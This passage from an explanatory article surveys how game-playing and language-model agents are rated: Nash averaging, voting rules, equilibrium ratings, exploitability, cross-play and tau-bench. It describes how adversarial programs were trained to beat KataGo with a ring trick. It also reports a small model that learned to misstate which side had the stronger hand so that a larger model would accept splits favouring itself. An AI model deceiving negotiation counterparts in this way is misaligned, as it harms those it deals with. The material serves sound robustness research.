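Small changes in the data can also cause large changes in ratings. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 has the slightest edge over agent 1, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of zero. If agent 1 has the slightest edge instead, it gets all the weight, and agent 2 drops to a clear last place with a rating of −1.5, although it still beats agent 3 in 82% of games.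 So a few games between agents 1 and 3 can decide where agent 2 ranks.

Nash averaging can weight tasks as well. One player picks agents, and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, counting humans as one, on 54 Atari video games. Humans tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the benchmark had too many games that suited existing programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

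Lanctot and colleagues object that the method discards most of the evidence. When they applied it to eight programs on 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. They then added a human and a player that moves at random. Four games again received all the weight, but only Breakout had been among the first four. The method also used only two of the eight tasks in AgentBench, a benchmark for language models. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

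Balduzzi and colleagues foresaw part of this objection. They call the equilibrium "a harsh master" and expect the method to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks. They also partly intend it to discard data, since easy tasks and weak agents should not decide who comes first. But when a result depends on two tasks, any flaw or noise in those tasks can distort it.

Some of the ties may come from how the method compares scores across games. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gave each Atari program one of four grades per game, based on its rank, instead of using rescaled scores. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to an earlier program, then came out strongest, even with the games chosen to be as unfavourable as possible.

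### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues use voting theory to rank agents. They treat the ranking of agents on each task or game as a vote, then combine the votes with a voting rule. Only the order of the agents within each task matters, so an evaluator can combine a race time with a basketball score without converting them to a common scale.

Their example is a competition with five events and three agents. The table shows the number of events in which each agent finished ahead of each of the others.

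| | Ahead of A | Ahead of B | Ahead of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Agent C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

C finished ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, so it is the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats every other one head to head. But A and C get the same Elo rating because each won six of its ten comparisons. A lost to C but beat B more often than C did. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each competitor ranked lower, produces the same tie. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the rating model behind LMArena ranks models in essentially the same way as a Borda count, which is why copies of other models can change its order.

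Other rules always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland's method counts how many opponents each agent beats. Ranked Pairs accepts the head-to-head results one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Maximal lotteries use a game like the one in Nash averaging, but the payoff is the number of votes by which one agent beats the other. This gives each agent a probability, and in this example C gets 100%. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winner or winners and repeat the process with the remaining agents.

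| | Picks the Condorcet winner | Unaffected by cloned agents | Keeps a shared winner when task sets merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column means that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins when the sets are combined. No rule that always returns a definite winner can have both this property and the one in the first column. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by returning probabilities when no agent beats all the others.

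The nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried gave steadier results than Nash averaging on the same data. All nine ranked Rainbow first on Atari, and the order of the eight programs barely changed when the researchers added a human and a random player. Every rule also ranked GPT-4 first on AgentBench.

They also tested predictions on about 31,000 games between human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal. They ranked the players with each method using most of the games, then checked how well each ranking matched the finishing orders in the rest. Copeland's method had the lowest error, significantly below Elo's, while the Borda count did worse than Elo. A voting rule can therefore predict better or worse than Elo, and the properties in the table are not enough to tell which.

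Voting rules also ignore the size of each win. In the poker tournament, a rule that treated each pairing as one vote would give Grok 4 no extra credit for winning 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini instead of 51%. This keeps one very weak opponent from distorting the ranking, but it discards the margin of victory, which matters to anyone playing for money.

### Equilibrium ratings for more than two sides

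Nash averaging requires two players with opposed interests. Chatbot leaderboards fit this poorly because each result depends on two models and a user's prompt. In 2025, two groups proposed ratings that treat the choice of prompt or task as a third player. This player's payoff is the size of the gap between the two models, whichever wins, so it does best by picking prompts that separate them.

When a game has three players, or players whose interests partly agree, different equilibria can give different ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −12.

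The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, both swerve with probability 11/12, and swerving and going straight are equally good. The maximum-entropy rule selects the third. The method was meant to ignore clones, but if the table lists "go straight" twice, the third equilibrium has the lowest entropy, so the rule selects a different one and the ratings change. For the driver who swerves in the new equilibrium, swerving is worth −1 and going straight is worth −12.

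Liu and colleagues solve this with a new measure of entropy that counts identical options as one. They start from the most even mix by this measure, with players who choose partly at random, and follow the equilibrium as the randomness shrinks. They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and then added copies of prompts on which that model did badly. With 250 copies its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but with 500 it was still first in the equilibrium ratings. When the copies were only approximate, the equilibrium rankings changed gradually. The researchers warn that the judge may prefer its own answers, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, but the experiment still validly tests whether copies change it.

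The choice of equilibrium matters even without clones. In the same data, Liu and colleagues found 128 equilibria in which players randomize, each with different ratings. They argue for the one they use because it does best when the players fail to settle on the same equilibrium. That criterion makes sense for drivers, who could crash if they follow different equilibria, but it is less clear why it should determine a language model's rank, since the "players" in this game are only a device for choosing weights.

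Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose a single equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who draws a joint plan at random and tells each player what to do. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option and ignoring the coordinator. The deviation rating of option $a'$ is the average change in a player's payoff if it makes that commitment:

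$$r(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G(a', a_{-}) - G(a)\big]$$

- $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the coordinator draws the joint plan $a$.
- $G(a)$ is the player's payoff if everyone follows the plan.
- $G(a', a_{-})$ is its payoff if it plays $a'$ and the others follow the plan.

At an equilibrium, no rating is above zero. The method searches for equilibria that make the highest rating as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings that cannot go lower and repeats the search for the rest. Several equilibria may remain, but they all give the same ratings. A cloned option only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already meets, so it doesn't change the ratings.

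Marris and colleagues applied this to August 2024 results on LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. Four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each did especially well on some tasks, as Claude did on generating code and Gemini on summarizing. The researchers consider the tie a fair description, because ranking models with different strengths requires a further judgement about which tasks matter. A buyer choosing one model still has to make that judgement.

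Game Arena uses an equilibrium rating for its Werewolf leaderboard. The rating is computed from a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the role (werewolf, seer, doctor or villager) that best separates them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoided a standard Nash equilibrium because it might put all the weight on one role and make the ranking depend on noise in that role's results. They chose an equilibrium that spreads the weight over as many models and roles as possible, and they reduced the influence of uncertain win rates. The models ranked in the same order as under Elo, with narrower confidence intervals. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't a hard test of either method because the Werewolf totals contained no cycles.

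### When repetition should count

Ignoring copies of an agent is easier to justify than ignoring copies of a task. If ten thousand people ask a chatbot for help with spreadsheets, their requests may look like copies of one task in the data, but each comes from a different person who needs help. Voting theory would count each person, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that discounting repeated votes is "in direct opposition to the spirit of social choice theory". Lanctot and colleagues similarly object that if copies of a task never matter, an evaluator cannot give a task more weight by including it more often.

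Marris and colleagues reply that anyone can submit any prompt to an open leaderboard any number of times, so a popular prompt may reflect one persistent person. Even honest visitors to a leaderboard may want different things than people who use the models at work. Both sides have a point, but an evaluator can't settle the dispute from the table of results, where ten thousand requests from one person look the same as one request each from ten thousand people. Evaluators need to know who sent the prompts. They could then limit how often each person counts, which would deal with one person flooding the leaderboard without discarding a need that many people share.

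An ordinary average is easiest to justify when a company knows which counterparts its agent will meet. If two thirds of them play rock, paper's 67% is the right forecast, and the equilibrium rating of zero would hide a real advantage. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method "removes control from the user", who may have good reason to want different weights. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) partly addresses this by computing a separate equilibrium for each context. On a dataset of language-model results, the winners differed by domain, with reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doing better in mathematics. But a company cannot learn from separate ratings how much mathematics its customers will ask for.

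A known mix is also useful only while it lasts. Customers with billing questions will probably keep asking them whichever model answers, so a company can take the weights from its own records. Opponents and trading partners, however, may adapt. If many firms deploy paper because most of the market plays rock, the rock players will lose money and some will switch to scissors. Marris and colleagues make the same point about averages that count every opponent equally: a strategy that loses often should become rarer, so beating it should count for less. An equilibrium rating allows for this adjustment but assumes it is complete, and real counterparts may take years to finish adjusting or never do so.

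## Average results and worst-case results

Opponents who adapt can abandon a losing strategy, and they can also look for one that beats a particular agent. An average score over a pool of opponents does not measure this risk, because the opponent best suited to beat the agent may be missing from the pool or may play only a few of the games.

Exploitability measures the risk for two-player zero-sum games. It is how much an agent loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it:

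$$e(a) = v - \min_b u(a,b)$$

- $v$ is the value of the game, meaning the expected payoff when both sides play an equilibrium.
- $u(a,b)$ is the expected payoff of agent $a$ against opponent $b$.
- The minimum covers every possible opponent, whether or not anyone has built it. (Nash averaging also looks for hard opponents, but only among the agents in the pool.)

A two-player zero-sum game has one value even if it has several equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that value on average against any opponent. Exploitability is therefore never negative, and it is zero only for equilibrium strategies. If the two seats differ, as in poker, an evaluator calculates exploitability for each seat and averages the two results.

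In small games, a computer can find exactly which opponent would do best against an agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming for games with hidden information. Its reason for the extra work is that an agent can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their particular flaws, while having serious flaws of its own.

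### The price of safety

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose eight of the ten opponents in the pool always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper.

| | Average in this pool | Result against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.70 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | −0.70 | −1 | 1 |
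| Even mix of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, even mix otherwise | +0.35 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

"Always rock" ranks first in this pool and "always paper" ranks last, but both are fully exploitable, since each loses every game to an opponent who knows its move in advance. Average strength therefore doesn't measure exploitability.

A strategy's worst-case result is also different from how much its results vary by chance. The even mix of rock, paper and scissors wins, draws and loses a third of its games each on average, so its results vary a great deal from run to run, yet no opponent can gain an edge over it. "Always rock" loses to "always paper" every time. Repeating a pairing shows how much chance affects the score, but it can't reveal a weakness that the opponent never attacks.

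The last row of the table shows the trade-off between exploiting others and being safe. An agent that plays rock more often wins more from the scissors players but loses more to a paper player. Which agent is best depends on how often the paper player turns up. If a share $h$ of future opponents always play paper and the rest resemble the current pool, "always rock" averages $0.7(1-h) - h$. This beats the even mix, which averages zero, until $h$ reaches about 41%.

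Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates how much a player gives up by playing safe, because every move does equally well against the even mix. In most games, some moves are mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy gains when an opponent makes them. It still scores lower than a strategy designed for that opponent.

### KataGo and its defences

The best-known example of strong average results with a severe weakness is KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. It learned mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

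The adversary started from random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with older and weaker versions. It learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's moves would have taught it ordinary Go. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

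The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a rule, a second round of training produced an adversary that exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, and then captured the ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

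The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts also learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, had beaten KataGo by 2022, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023).

This would barely change KataGo's score on an ordinary leaderboard. If KataGo beat all 100 opponents in a pool every time, and the organiser replaced one of them with the adversary, KataGo's average win rate would fall by about one percentage point. But equilibrium play wins half its games when the colours are shared equally, so an opponent that wins 97% puts KataGo's exploitability at 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50.

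KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The resulting program no longer lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against this program and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes the board by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

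| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Most of the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo's training on some rings did not carry over to others. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect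 the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against itself.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defences also stopped the old attacks, and over the nine rounds, learning to resist attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. A fixed adversary is a weak test of a defence, because a program can learn to beat that adversary and remain vulnerable to the next one.

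Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 set openings. That is an improvement against the old attack, but it doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since adopted transformers, and that it now plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. Given the vision-transformer experiment, better ordinary play is not enough reason to think the weakness has gone.

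### Language models against equilibrium play

For language models, the closest comparison with perfect play comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which generates new two-player betting games with cards. *GENSTRAT* computed the equilibrium for 27 of its 50 games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy, in both seats. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88. Each model played only four matches per game, so the frontier average is uncertain by about a quarter of a chip either way.

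The researchers also scored 66,306 tournament decisions by regret, the number of chips an action loses compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. Frontier models chose a zero-regret action 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third. The weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 99.1% overall. However, the researchers scored only two of the 16 hardest games, since most of the others are too large to solve on one machine.

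These results show that the frontier models make few outright mistakes, but the models could still be easy to exploit. Always playing rock also breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, and every move has zero regret, because rock does as well as anything else against an even mix of the three. An equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit a predictable player, because it plays a fixed strategy that is safe against everyone.

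In one of the three-card games, for example, both players know who holds the queen, so a bet against the queen must come from the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the queen. GPT-5.4 folds, which was right in the tournament because the bettor almost always had the king. But an opponent who knew that GPT-5.4 folds could bluff with every jack.

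Shadarevian and colleagues tested how predictable the models were by giving each one the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy randomizes its actions. No model randomized as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these points. They estimate that an opponent could use this predictability to gain 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. These amounts are small, but the calculation assumes that each model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so it leaves out anything an opponent could gain from the model's other decisions.

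Predictability hurts players more in games that depend almost entirely on being unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on several versions of the game, though none were among the largest frontier models. In one version, the winner gets twice as much as the loser whichever actions they choose, and the equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. In the matching role, the models that reasoned before answering almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 replies. The average over all the prompts hides this pattern because Foster varied the order of the actions, and the models in that role chose each action about half the time overall.

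The even split therefore came from the experiment's design. An opponent who knew the order could have taken the larger prize every time against Gemma, earning a third more than at equilibrium. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had found similar all-or-nothing choices in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Foster also gave the models a random-number tool. When he told them which probabilities to use, they followed them closely. When they had to choose their own strategy, some left the tool unused, especially as their own prize for one action grew. In the replies he read, several models worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single action anyway, one with the words "But since I have to pick one". Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna gave opponents no measurable gain. (These figures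 include versions with unequal prizes, which are not zero-sum, so they are not strictly exploitability.)

### When a hidden weakness matters

A high average can hide a fatal weakness, as KataGo's did. Whether the average misleads depends on who the agent will meet. KataGo's record accurately predicted its results against people who had never heard of the ring trick.

Real opponents may also never find the weakness. Training KataGo took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, so an attack that needs up to 14% as much computing is beyond a casual opponent. But this protects an agent only until someone finds the weakness. After the program had found the ring trick, people could use it without repeating the computation.

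Nobody can compute the true worst case in a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary may exist. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to find, and these results alone can't show which. For the same reason, a leaderboard of estimated exploitability could favour the agent that was attacked least thoroughly.

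Outside two-player zero-sum games, it is not even clear what to estimate. In the game of chicken described earlier, a driver's payoff is 1, −1 or about −0.08, depending on the equilibrium, so there is no single value from which to measure a loss. Results against the worst opponent are not very informative either, because a buyer who refuses every offer leaves every seller with nothing, however well the seller bargains. A self-interested buyer is a more realistic threat, but then the result depends on what that buyer wants. An agent that accepts the first offer in a market is clearly easy to exploit, but the size of its loss depends on which price counts as fair.

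All of these objections are weaker when opponents can test a deployed agent repeatedly. Opponents only need to find an attack that improves their own result, and they can do that without knowing the value of the game or finding the worst possible attack. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a mixed-motive negotiation game. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes misstated which side had the stronger hand while proposing a split that favoured itself, and the larger model accepted. When the small model was trained the same way against agents that answered cooperation with cooperation and punished defection, it did not find a way to exploit them and learned to cooperate.

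Current models can also exploit information about how an opponent plays. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs in five solved games and scored them from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. With the opponent's program in the prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1. Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. The main GENSTRAT tournament could not show this because the models played single deals, with no memory of earlier deals or information about their opponents.

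Widespread use makes the problem worse. Foster notes that people who delegate decisions to the same model may share its biases, so an opponent could learn a weakness from one copy and use it against the others. His experiment did not test whether the biases persist in other settings. The operator can respond, and the Go results suggest that fixing a known weakness takes much less effort than finding a new one. But the operator first has to notice the losses, and each fix in Go left other weaknesses to find.

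The average is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing an agent that will meet each opponent once, if opponents don't share what they learn. It overestimates how well an agent will do if it handles refunds or trades all day, because the same people can try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that work. For such an agent, evaluators could publish the average and the strongest attack found, along with how much computing power the search used and whether a person can carry out the attack by hand. Tseng and colleagues assess Go programs in a similar way. A weakness that takes 5% of the agent's training compute to find is a different risk from one that takes ten times the training compute, even if both make the agent lose every game.

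## Scores earned with familiar partners and simulated users

An agent can also do worse than its score suggests when its counterpart wants it to succeed, as in a cooperative game or a customer-service call. The counterpart in the test may have habits that later ones don't share, in which case the score is a poor predictor of how well the agent will do with them. Cooperative games show this most clearly, because researchers can pair any two agents and compare the results.

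### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is its result when paired with itself or with the partner it trained with. Its cross-play score is its result with partners that were trained or built separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing.

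A pair that practises together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. So will any other pair, but probably with a different lever. Suppose agents A and B both learned to pull lever 4 in separate training runs, and agent C learned to pull lever 7. Pairing every agent with every other gives this matrix:

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
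| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. If $J_{ij}$ is the average score when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $j$ the second, then for $n$ agents

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_{ii} \qquad\qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}$$

The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, which here is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. With many agents spread evenly over the nine levers, the cross-play score would average only 0.11.

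The 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could single out, so two agents that both reason this way score 0.9 even if they have never met. An agent that always pulls this lever ranks last in self-play but first in cross-play.

Self-play is still the right measure for some uses. If a company runs a warehouse with copies of one agent that work only with each other, it needs to know how well those copies work together, and self-play measures that.

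### Private conventions in Hanabi

Most of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The game ends if the team plays three cards wrongly.

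Hints are scarce, so good players make them carry extra meaning. Two agents that train together can develop such meanings by chance. Suppose one happens to give a blue hint when its partner's first card is useless, and the partner happens to discard that card. The team does slightly better than usual, and training reinforces both choices. After enough games, "blue" means "discard your first card". The rules don't favour blue for this purpose, so another pair may use green or give blue a different meaning. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, and another that interpreted the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

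Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. One player's blue may be the other's green, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working and the agents drop it. They can still use a code that treats all colours alike. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues compared four training methods. They trained 12 agents with each, using four network designs and three random seeds (the starting points for the random choices in training). The standard method was the leading method for Hanabi at the time. The card-prediction variant also trains an agent to guess which of its own cards are playable.

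| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The four methods' self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so a leaderboard of those scores would show them as practically tied. With unfamiliar partners, the best method earns almost nine times as many points as the worst. Cross-play averages also depend on which agents are in the pool. Removing the second group's worst agent raises the group's average from 15.32 to 18.28.

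The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

Even a cross-play score can be far off as a forecast of how an agent will score with people. The self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but with people it scored less than half its cross-play score. Cross-play ranked the two agents correctly, but two agents are too few to show that it usually does.

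### Partners the agent has not met

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial Hanabi partners that play like people. The researchers trained networks to imitate players in more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them with further practice while penalizing departures from the human style. Each entrant plays 1,000 games with these partners, which stay on the organizers' server so that nobody can train against them. The table shows some of the two-player results.

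| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to partner an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents not to read hidden meanings into each other's moves, ranked first without using any human games. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied group of self-play agents, including half-trained ones. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games. Its score nearly doubled when the prompt explained the human players' conventions. Much of its trouble therefore came from not knowing conventions that people can look up.

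The medians add something that the means hide. In this challenge a team that loses all its lives scores zero, so partnerships tend to go very well or collapse. Other-Play has a slightly lower mean than Fictitious Co-Play but a median three points higher. (The zero rule also means that Other-Play's 13.91 here is not comparable with its 15.75 in the earlier test, where teams kept their points.)

These partners are simulations trained on games played by people who share a written collection of strategies, which casual players may not know. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet checked the results against live players.

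In Overcooked, another common test, two chefs share a kitchen and earn points for loading onions into a pot, cooking soup and serving it. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with five methods and tested each agent with both its training partners and four unfamiliar scripted partners. Their method, PopPlay, uses a language model to write programs for varied training partners. CoMeDi, an older method, trains partners whose conventions clash with each other.

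| Training method | With training partners | With new partners |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 313 | 86 |
| PopPlay | 212 | 121 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 157 | 41 |
| Self-play | 134 | 63 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 126 | 34 |

Every method did worse with new partners, and a different method scored highest. The first column is a weak basis for comparing methods because each had different training partners. The averages in the second column have large uncertainties because they come from five training runs that varied widely.

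The results for each partner explain the collapse. In self-play, the agents mostly loaded onions, so the agent trained to work with them never learned to load onions itself. It scored 242 with a partner that loads the pot and starts it cooking, but 0 with a partner that only serves soup, because nobody brought any onions.

PopPlay's lead also depends on the mix of new partners. It was ahead with the two partners that load the pot, while CoMeDi was ahead with the two that serve. Each type made up half of the test, but CoMeDi would have led if the serving partners had made up more than about two thirds.

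Scores do not always drop with new partners. In a foraging game that Teiletche and colleagues also used, the self-play agent scored 0.81 with new partners and 0.78 with familiar ones. Agents have less opportunity to develop private conventions when gathering food than when dividing up the work in a kitchen.

Most cross-play studies create "unfamiliar" partners by rerunning the same training code with another random seed. Two companies that both adopted the training method Other-Play would write their own code, and small differences between the two might produce agents that don't work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with the cooperative game Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and trained eight agents with each. Half of the versions played too badly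 to use. Among the other 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

This supports the usual shortcut for one method in one game, but a single team wrote all the versions, and every agent came from the same basic method. Scores can change a lot with human partners, who don't come from any training method. The Hanabi agent scored 20.99 with agents trained the same way but only 9.15 with people. The Concordia contest for language-model agents avoided the shortcut by scoring entrants with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive settings.

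### How tau-bench tests a customer-service agent

In conversational benchmarks the unfamiliar partner is a human customer, and the familiar one is usually a simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the customer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. A typical task runs as follows:

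1. The simulated user receives private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.
2. The agent receives the shop's policies and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. It does not see the customer's instructions.
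3. The two exchange messages. The agent has to find out who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept instead, and then make the changes that the policies allow.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final version. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer was supposed to get.
5. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

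The mean reward is the task-success rate. (Later audits found faults in some of the tasks and checks.)

The benchmark's other measure is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. It matters because a shop wants an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at each of $T$ tasks and succeeds $c_t$ times at task $t$, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

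The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, if four of five attempts succeeded, both attempts succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs.

Seshadri and colleagues, for example, ran the shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks so that three had no successes, three had one, and so on up to five. The average success rate on these tasks is therefore 50%, but pass^2 is 33% and pass^3 is 25%. Only three of the 18 tasks succeeded every time, so pass^5 is 17%.

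A high pass^k shows that an agent behaves consistently with one kind of customer. All $k$ attempts use the same user model with the same instructions, so they differ only through random variation in the agent's and user model's replies. Real people with the same problem would differ much more.

### Changing only the simulated user

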